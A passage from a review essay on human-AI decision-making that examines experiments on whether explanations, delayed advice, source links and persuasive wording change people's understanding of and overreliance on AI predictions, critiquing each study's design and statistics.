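The difference in time, which looks like the most dramatic result, partly reflects work that involves no reflection on the model. The control group took four to six times as long, or about 15 extra minutes, but people in that group had to find suitable functions, write code and fix it when it failed, while everyone else had charts from the start. The control group's times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes around a mean of just under 20. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to record how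 long people explored the data before answering.

Writing code may still have helped. Someone who plots income against age has to decide that age matters and choose what to compare it with, and then has a reason to look at the result. The control group read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others, and was more cautious about its own answers and about using the model in practice.

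The control group also had access to some explanations. Its notebook contained hints towards code for measuring each feature's importance, and a link to a tool for explaining single predictions. The hint for the question about the model's prediction for one person contained the kind of chart that the other groups saw immediately. Control participants opened three of the five hints on average, so many probably saw such charts after they had started thinking about a question.

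In that respect, the experiment is closer to the claim in *Sensible AI* than it might seem from its comparison of people with and without a tool. But it varied whether people had a tool, not when they saw the same explanation. People without one also had to ask for help, write code and work for longer, and they saw fewer charts. Any of these differences could have raised their scores.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues also found that people who answered more accurately were less confident (r = −0.25) and more inclined to suspect errors in the data (r = 0.30). They suggest that designers could make use of doubt and difficulty. But these correlations pool all five groups, and the control group was both the most accurate and the most cautious. Whatever made that group do better could explain the correlations, even if doubt didn't improve anyone's accuracy.

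### Novices and experts read the same charts differently

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people resist a ready-made explanation. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience made no difference to satisficing overall, although people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that the chart made most obvious.

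*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) looked at this more closely with 23 data scientists, 12 classed as experts and 11 as novices. Kaur is also an author of this study, so all three studies come from overlapping teams. The participants joined a video call, explored data on *Titanic* passengers with SHAP charts while thinking aloud, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

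The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. The difference is two thirds of a question, scores within each group varied by much more than that, and the researchers report no significance test. These scores are not good evidence that the novices understood the model better.

The two groups' methods are more informative. Experts started by asking what the data was for and what they expected to find, then used SHAP as one check among several. They studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Novices moved quickly to the charts and built their understanding from them. They examined colours and axes closely, remembered details, and went back to the charts before answering. This thoroughness helped them because many of the questions tested whether people could read SHAP charts.

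The charts would have been less useful if they had reflected a fault in the data, because novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model. One novice found it obvious that passengers with expensive tickets survived, since they probably had more lifeboats. Several experts noticed signs that the model had learned from unusual records, but they blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that the chart had helped to reveal it. People in the 2020 survey had made the opposite mistake, doubting the model when someone had tampered with the chart.

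The labels "novice" and "expert" need some caution. Naqvi and colleagues grouped participants using a test of AI knowledge with a cut-off of 67%, then moved participants between groups if their interviews suggested a different level. They call these moves rare, but their list of participants shows that seven of the 11 novices scored above the cut-off, and one tied for the highest score in the study. One of the experts scored 45%. Nobody was older than 30, and half of the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience, so the study compares people at slightly different points early in their careers.

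SHAP users did far better here than those in the 2024 experiment, who scored 42.4%. The questions and data differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But these participants also had charts from the start, and they spent about a third of their session, which lasted over an hour, exploring them. A researcher watched and prompted them to keep explaining their reasoning. Naqvi and colleagues noticed that novices became more accurate with the complicated charts as they went on. Perhaps an immediate explanation does little harm when something else makes people think about it, but this study can't establish that because everyone in it thought aloud.

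### Who was taking part?

Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on Reddit forums about machine learning and on LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on the knowledge test. In the interviews, most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and personal contacts, and asked everyone to keep their cameras on.

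The researchers found this out only because they spoke to people. For both the 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment, they advertised partly on social media, offered gift cards and collected answers online. Kaur, Nori and colleagues dropped 56 of 253 survey responses, mostly for repeated or meaningless text, and Kaur, Conrad and colleagues dropped seven for text that looked like spam. These filters don't catch plausible answers from people who have exaggerated their experience.

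Both studies took place before chatbots were widely used, so participants probably didn't cheat in the same way. Unqualified participants could still explain some of the near-random answers in 2024, and some of the survey respondents who couldn't say what an axis measured. But unqualified participants are unlikely to explain why the control group did better, because random assignment should have spread them across all five groups.

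### A tool that starts from examples

The tools in these studies give the user a finished summary of the model. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues took the opposite approach in *What Did My AI Learn?* (2022), designing a tool around how data scientists form their own understanding of a model. They describe this process as sensemaking. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists its four steps: people collect inputs and outputs, organise them into patterns, form hypotheses about the model's behaviour, and assess those hypotheses.

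Their tool, AIFinnity, supports these steps for models that work with images and text. If a captioning model describes a snowboard as a skateboard, a user might gather similar pictures, suspect that the model ignores the snow, and look for more pictures that could disprove this. The user has to build the explanation, much as the experts in the *Titanic* study started from their own hypotheses.

Cabrera and colleagues asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using AIFinnity to choose a captioning model. They found that the tool's steps matched the way participants thought, and participants used it to discover and confirm various behaviours in the models. The study is encouraging, but it had no comparison group, so participants might have discovered as much by browsing captions on their own.

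Giving people the means to test a hypothesis is not enough either. Someone doing the census task could have used Google's What-If Tool to change an age from 37 to 38 and look for a suspicious jump in the predicted chance of a high income. But in the 2024 experiment, people with the tool answered no better than people with static charts. AIFinnity may do better because it leads users to form a hypothesis before they test it, but Cabrera and colleagues did not compare it with a tool without that step.

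## Does showing the AI's output later reduce overreliance?

A simpler way to make people think is to show the tool's output later, without otherwise changing the tool. Nearly all experimenters who tried this delayed both the prediction and the explanation and then measured decisions, so they tested overreliance more directly than understanding.

### Forcing people to think about a meal

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the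 second most carbohydrate.

Each participant worked under two of the study's conditions. One condition showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each replacement. Three others were cognitive forcing designs, in which participants had to click a button to see the output, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then choose whether to change it. Another condition had no AI.

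| | No AI | Output shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. For whole decisions, including the replacement, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

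Accuracy across all the meals didn't improve either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that the forcing groups did slightly worse when it was right, finding about 67% of the correct ingredients, compared with about 72% for people who saw the output immediately. As in the invented example of the 100 yes/no decisions, reliance changed even though overall accuracy was similar.

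Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and reported their combined results, so the study can't show whether waiting, asking or answering first works best. It also can't show whether the explanation mattered, since the AI's suggestion and explanation always appeared together.

The forcing designs helped, but people rated them as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a hospital or bank let its staff choose a design, they would probably choose a less protective one.

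To see who benefited, the researchers also split participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in the trait, forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among people low in it, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups.

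There is limited evidence that forcing helps people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. Both gains were significant, but the researchers tested each group separately and did not report a test of whether the gains differed. Later work gives the idea some support. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

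### When answering first makes things worse

The student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues tested the timing of the AI's prediction and the highlighting of facts separately, whereas the meal experiment had combined them. About half of the participants saw the prediction immediately, and the others answered first. In each group, some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the three facts about the student that best matched it, highlighted in the table of data.

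People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction (the two-step workflow) followed its wrong predictions more often than people in the one-step workflow, whether or not they saw explanations. The effect was 0.46 on the log-odds scale, so their odds of following a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people in the one-step workflow had followed 40% of the wrong predictions, people in the two-step workflow would have followed about 51%. However, the AI made only four mistakes, the same four for everyone, so the result may be partly due to those particular students.

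Explanations made no detectable difference to overreliance, but they did affect reported trust. Average trust was higher with explanations in the two-step workflow (3.34 out of 5, versus 3.20 without) and lower with them in the one-step workflow (3.09, versus 3.25 without). A researcher who tested only one workflow could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how explanations affect trust in the other.

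Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model supplied the advice, and its verdict was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs with no advice and 40 with the verdict beside the faces. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The published percentages can be converted into error rates for right and wrong verdicts:

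| | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Errors when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

Overall accuracy was about the same, but people who answered first made significantly more errors when the AI was wrong. Most of these errors came from people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Because their answers matched, they weren't shown the AI's verdict and had no reason to recheck. The rest came from people who first answered correctly and then changed their answer.

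Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delayed advice could reduce overreliance. They base this partly on how often people accepted wrong advice after seeing it. This happened in 0.9% of all decisions when the advice followed a conflicting answer, and in 2.1% when it appeared beside the faces. But the first figure leaves out everyone who made the AI's mistake unprompted, while the second includes people who would have done so. Someone who makes the same mistake alone hasn't relied on the AI, but a passport officer who did so would still let the wrong person through.

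An experiment on exercise advice found no clear difference between showing the AI's output immediately and showing it later. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people, divided among five conditions, to choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion of pilates, with an explanation of why it was better than resistance training, which the software predicted many people would choose. Others chose first, and the explanation then compared pilates with their choice.

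The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how much they learned about choosing exercises. But people who had to choose first felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI. The researchers had expected this, because getting AI comments after every decision can feel like micromanagement. The two groups also saw different comparisons, so timing was not the only difference between them.

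### Letting people ask

People may resent unwanted advice, so some designers let users choose when to request it. In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared beside the faces. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, which they did about 27% of the time.

People followed the AI's verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. As a result, asking did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. When they did not ask, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong, but they also missed verdicts that would have corrected their own errors. The option to ask slightly lowered accuracy on pairs the AI got right. Accuracy was somewhat higher on pairs the AI got wrong, but not significantly. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

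That is a poor trade-off with an AI this accurate. The AI was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on cases where it was right cancels a gain of about 12 points on cases where it was wrong. A border agency might still accept the trade-off if wrongly admitting someone were much worse than wrongly stopping them, but the design would not help people tell good advice from bad.

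### Why the results differ

In the meal experiment, looking at the photograph first gave people grounds for rejecting a bad suggestion, because whenever the AI was wrong, it had missed an ingredient visible on the plate. Someone who had already noticed the rice, for example, could see that the AI had not listed it. People could not check the AI this way in the student task, because the data didn't show whether a second-year student would eventually graduate. Guessing first from the student's grades and tuition debts gave them little basis for rejecting a confident prediction.

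The effect of a delay also depends on how much people overrely on the AI without one. People who saw the meal suggestions right away followed 64% of the wrong ones. People who saw the AI's verdict beside the faces agreed with only 28% of its wrong verdicts. Nearly as many, 26%, matched the answers people gave before seeing any advice, so a delay could do little because there was almost no overreliance to reduce. Face matching was also easy for these participants, whose unaided first answers were right about 88% of the time.

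The face-matching results offer some evidence that people anchored on their first answers. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time, even though the AI was much more accurate than they were overall. But they switched in 59% of the conflicts in which the AI was right and in only 16% of those in which it was wrong, so they could often tell whether the AI was right.

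Participants' caution was also more reasonable than the AI's accuracy suggests. The AI was wrong 7.5% of the time overall, but in about 36% of the cases where it disagreed with a participant, because people usually agreed with it when it was right. Judging participants by the AI's overall accuracy would therefore count some sensible doubt as underreliance.

In the student experiment, answering first made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, which anchoring can't explain. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put effort into a first choice became more open to the AI's suggestion. A prediction shown right after someone's answer may also look like a correction, whereas people who see the prediction and the data together have no answer of their own to correct. The experiment did not test either explanation.

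A delay may help only if people have time to use it. Spillner and colleagues report that participants spent an average of seven seconds on each task, which is little time to study a table of exam results and family background. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied time directly. They asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending a choice. People had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

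With 30 minutes, people who started on their own wrote better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start, but with 10 minutes they wrote worse ones. In the longer session, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents, which suggests that they had taken in less of what they were judging. The groups' assessments of their own thinking barely differed. Zhi and colleagues did not measure overreliance, and they delayed a whole chatbot rather than a prediction or an explanation. Even so, their experiment is good evidence that thinking independently before getting AI help can be worthwhile when there is enough time.

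For simpler decisions, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) similarly reports that under time pressure, people decided significantly faster if they saw the AI's advice first, while overreliance rose marginally among people who saw it afterwards. A two-step workflow may therefore work worst in a busy emergency room, where the extra time it takes also matters most.

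Incentives also differed, but they don't explain the pattern well. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone a flat £3 for a hypothetical task and gave no feedback after each decision. They point out that careless participants should have made the two-step workflow look good, because the easiest choice was to accept the AI's answer in the one-step version and to keep one's own in the two-step version, but they found the opposite. The meal experiment offered little more, a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch of participants, yet forcing reduced overreliance there.

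Stronger incentives can reduce overreliance on AI, but they can also give people a reason to avoid its explanations. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger bonuses for correct answers reduced overreliance (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, and people who saw them were more likely to override it. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

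Prior knowledge seems to affect trust more than behaviour, at least in the student experiment. People who said they knew enough about universities reported more trust in the two-step workflow, while those who said they knew little reported more trust in the one-step workflow. Neither group relied on the AI detectably more than the other. But participants rated their own knowledge, and real expertise might matter more. In an experiment that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

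Studies also disagree partly because they use different comparisons. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Green and Chen found in 2019 that a two-step workflow improved people's performance. They compared it with a condition with explanations, so the improvement could have come from the delay, the absence of explanations or both.

### Delaying only the explanation

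None of these delays directly tests the sensemaking argument of Kaur, Adar and colleagues, because it is about reflecting on a prediction before seeing the explanation.

Of the experiments that measured decisions, the remaining face-matching experiment comes closest to testing this. All 77 participants saw the AI's verdict immediately. For half of the pairs they also saw a similarity score, such as 72%, and for the other half they could press a key to see it. Kokje and colleagues told them that a score above 60% counted as a match. Letting participants choose whether to see the score made no significant difference to accuracy, either overall or when the AI was wrong.

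The researchers report that people followed the AI less often after asking for the score, and they conclude that on-demand scores reduced overreliance. But people chose when to ask, and they did so for only about 13% of the pairs. They probably asked when they already doubted the verdict, as Kokje and colleagues suggest, so that doubt may have caused both the request and the rejection. The comparison between randomly assigned conditions is the better test, and it showed no benefit.

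A similarity score is also barely an explanation. It shows how similar the model rated two faces but not which features the model used, so nobody could detect a shortcut from it. Richer explanations may work differently. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 object-classification study in which Papenkordt offered written explanations on demand. People who requested them followed the AI more, which reduced underreliance but left overreliance unchanged.

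Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied the timing of explanations in *When to Explain?*. Their 303 participants used either a biased or an unbiased AI and received an early explanation, a late one or both. Early explanations seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and late ones when it was not. People who received both tended to feel that their trust was better matched to the AI, although some of the content was repetitive.

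This result seems to count against the sensemaking argument, because the early explanation did better with a biased AI, the kind users need to see through. It fits better with the idea that an explanation can itself surprise people into thinking. But Chen and colleagues measured how people perceived their trust, their understanding and the interface. Someone can feel that an early explanation helped them judge a biased AI and still follow its biased advice.

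In research on self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, an "early" explanation often means one given before the machine acts, when a passenger may want to know what is about to happen. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, reports that such explanations have improved trust and understanding in earlier research, but that the best timing remains unclear, especially when people are busy. A passenger preparing for a sudden stop has different needs from a loan officer deciding whether a prediction is sound.

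A secondary experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) varied only when the explanation appeared. Participants predicted whether an applicant had repaid a loan, with an AI's prediction available, and stated how much they would pay for an explanation they could see either before or after deciding. Some also had private information about the applicant. Participants undervalued the explanations even when these complemented what they knew and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how the explanation would help in each possible situation.

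That finding is about demand for explanations. If people don't expect an explanation to help, they may miss useful information when a tool shows explanations only on request. The late explanation in this experiment also came after people had made their decision, so it couldn't change what they decided. Kaur and colleagues want people to reflect between the prediction and the explanation, while they can still act on both.

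| Experiment | What came later | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Prediction and explanation | Decisions, user ratings | Less overreliance, same accuracy |
| Spillner and colleagues, students | Prediction, with or without explanation | Decisions, reported trust | More overreliance |
| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise | Prediction and explanation | Decisions, learning, user experience | Same accuracy and learning, worse experience |
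| Kokje and colleagues, verdict on request | Prediction | Decisions | Same accuracy |
| Kokje and colleagues, verdict after conflict | Prediction | Decisions, confidence | Same accuracy, more errors when the AI was wrong |
| Kokje and colleagues, score on request | Similarity score only | Decisions | Same accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues, biased or unbiased AI | Explanation | Users' perceptions | Best timing depended on bias |
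| Chan, loans | Explanation | Willingness to pay | People undervalued explanations |

None of these experiments showed people a prediction, had them reflect on it before seeing a full explanation, and then tested whether they understood the model. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, everyone saw the prediction before the explanation, so no group received an immediate explanation for comparison.

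The student experiment offers some indirect evidence. If immediate explanations caused overreliance by replacing people's own thinking, answering first should have helped most in the groups that saw explanations. Instead, it increased overreliance with or without explanations, and there was no significant interaction. But those participants had thought about the students rather than the model, and seven seconds with a table of grades may not be the kind of reflection Kaur and colleagues had in mind in their sensemaking argument.

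## How does the content of an explanation change reliance?

The experiments on timing delayed very different kinds of information, from carbohydrate estimates to a similarity score alone. An explanation's content may matter more than its timing. An explanation that is merely persuasive makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, while one they can check widens the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

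### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) suspected that earlier studies had overstated how helpful explanations were. In one of those studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that pushed people towards its answers would have raised their scores.

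To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. More than 1,600 people signed up to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

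Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when the explanations also covered the case for the opposite answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

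Written explanations had clearly helped with the same kind of logic question in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The results may differ because of how the researchers prepared the explanations. Bansal and colleagues took the explanations of right answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so the arguments for wrong answers were about as good as those for right ones.

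*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports the opposite result. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits and an AI that picked the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line along the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The line made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares.

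### What checking costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their result with a cost-benefit model. The earlier rule about effort compared checking with not checking. Their model adds the option of ignoring the AI and doing the task alone. People choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, though not necessarily consciously.

Suppose that a right answer is worth 100 points and that effort costs points too. Solving a maze costs 10, 25 or 60 points, depending on its size. Tracing the coloured line costs 5. Following written directions ("left, up, right...") costs 15, 25 or 40. Both ways of checking always reveal a mistake, after which the user has to solve the maze. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the average returns are:

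| | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Solve the maze alone | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| Trace the line | 93 | 90 | 83 |
| Follow the written directions | 83 | 70 | 48 |

For example, tracing the line in a large maze returns 100 − 5 − (0.2 × 60) = 83 points.

In a small maze, the user should think with or without an explanation, so there is little overreliance to reduce. In a large maze, the user should check the AI's answer if a line shows the route, and otherwise accept it. Written directions contain the same route but take too much effort to follow. The experiments largely match this pattern. People overrelied more with written directions than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and written directions did no better than the answer alone. In medium mazes, the line also reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone,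 as the example predicts, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The model also fits the finding that people overrelied less when bonuses were larger (50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent). Another experiment measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They valued the coloured line more than written directions by about 19 credits out of 100, worth roughly two cents. The amount was small, but the preference was clear.

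By the same arithmetic, users have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its answers earns 95 points on average, while tracing the line earns 92 in the large maze and less than 95 in the others. A user who cares only about points should then never check. Checking in the large maze would be worthwhile only if the check itself took away less than two points. Explanations therefore have to become easier to check as models become more accurate, or people will have good reason to ignore them.

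Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking almost effortless in one version, where the line showing the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect an illegal move could reject the route without a person, and few real tools can locate their own mistakes.

### The same scores as text, bars and highlights

Putting the line into words made the maze explanation harder to use and no more persuasive, but feature attributions can be very persuasive in words. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, from the same team as the student-dropout experiment, tested attributions in three formats: coloured highlights in the table of student data, a bar chart and a longer text. A fourth group saw only the prediction. All 283 participants answered first and could then revise their answers.

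When people disagreed with the AI, those who saw a text explanation had about 6.5 times the odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with those who saw no explanation. Those who saw bar charts had about 4.9 times the odds, and highlighting made no clear difference. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval for text runs from about 2 to 22.

Much of this switching happened whether or not the AI was right. People with no experience of AI who read the text switched in 77% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text often persuaded them but barely helped them spot the AI's mistakes. People with AI experience did better with text, switching in 51% of disagreements when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. But with bar charts, they switched more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

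Some of the difference between formats may come from the use of different AIs. The researchers collected the data on highlighting and bare predictions in an earlier round, with a simulated AI whose answers they had set in advance. For the text and bar charts, they used a real model and SHAP scores. They also broke the results down by experience, but the groups were small and they did not test the differences statistically.

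Participants paid little attention to the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Quick decisions were at least as accurate as slow ones, so participants weren't simply careless. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer. People generally spent only about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. This fits Weick's view that deliberate sensemaking begins with a surprise. It also means that an explanation gets the least scrutiny when the user and the AI have made the same mistake.

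### Plain reasons and persuasive ones

If people skim explanations, careful wording may add little to the effect of having an explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether an adult earned more than a set income or whether a pupil would pass a course. They had help from a language model that was right roughly 70% of the time.

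Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made it harder to skip.

The neutral explanation produced the clearest rise in reliance compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The moderately persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme version slowed people down and had no clear effect on reliance, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off.

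None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred on trials where the AI was wrong. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it would explain why accuracy didn't improve. If people had followed the AI five percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would have risen by only about two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), and a rise concentrated on the AI's mistakes would cancel that gain.

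More traditional explanations did no better in an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that people using the same kind of census data were more accurate with an AI's prediction than without it, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

Written explanations may still help people understand a model. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues, who turned SHAP scores into short narratives. People who read the narratives tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores, but they did not agree with its decisions any more or less often.

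### Links to sources

Another approach is to give people something outside the explanation to check it against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer, then opened a source, noticed the error and corrected it.

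In the experiment that followed, 308 people answered eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions with help from an imaginary chatbot that was right half the time. Each person saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
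| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers sound more likely. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. People agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw sources with an explanation than when they saw sources alone.

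However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, although those who clicked may have been more doubtful or more careful to begin with. Links can also persuade people who don't open them. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that came without any.

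Only three questions had explanations that contradicted themselves. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

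### Evidence on the same screen

In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, the documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, including the AI's explanation.

One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research:

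| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups were not significant, so the explanations did not detectably mislead people or help them to discriminate. But they did replace some reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. Kaur and colleagues would expect explanations to displace people's own effort in this way, though here the lost effort did no measurable harm.

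One possible reason is that the explanations quoted the documents. For the claim that a windmill can never generate the energy that went into building it, the explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much "in three years or less". The passage itself gave readers a reason to doubt the claim, and they could open the document to check the quotation.

Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the documents, so they can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants could also reject a verdict by asking for more research instead of choosing the opposite answer, which probably made rejection easier than in the other experiments. Sun's thesis includes the same study as a chapter, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

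Users can also find evidence persuasive for poor reasons. The researchers removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, so a misleading document full of numbers might have fooled them.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people identified birds with help from an AI, and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong or misleading. Such an explanation might mention a red crest on a bird that has none. Incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. A bad explanation could in principle warn people that the advice is bad too, but they presumably need some expertise to recognise a false description. A beginner may instead take it as a lesson in what to look for.

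In a second experiment from the same summary, people identified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone. Wrong explanations can therefore harm later decisions too, because people learn from them.

"Incorrect" here means wrong about the bird or the building, not unfaithful to the model. A faithful explanation could show that a model identified a bird by the branch it was sitting on. That would be a good reason to distrust the model, but a beginner might conclude that the branch helps identify the bird.

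### When people can tell right advice from wrong

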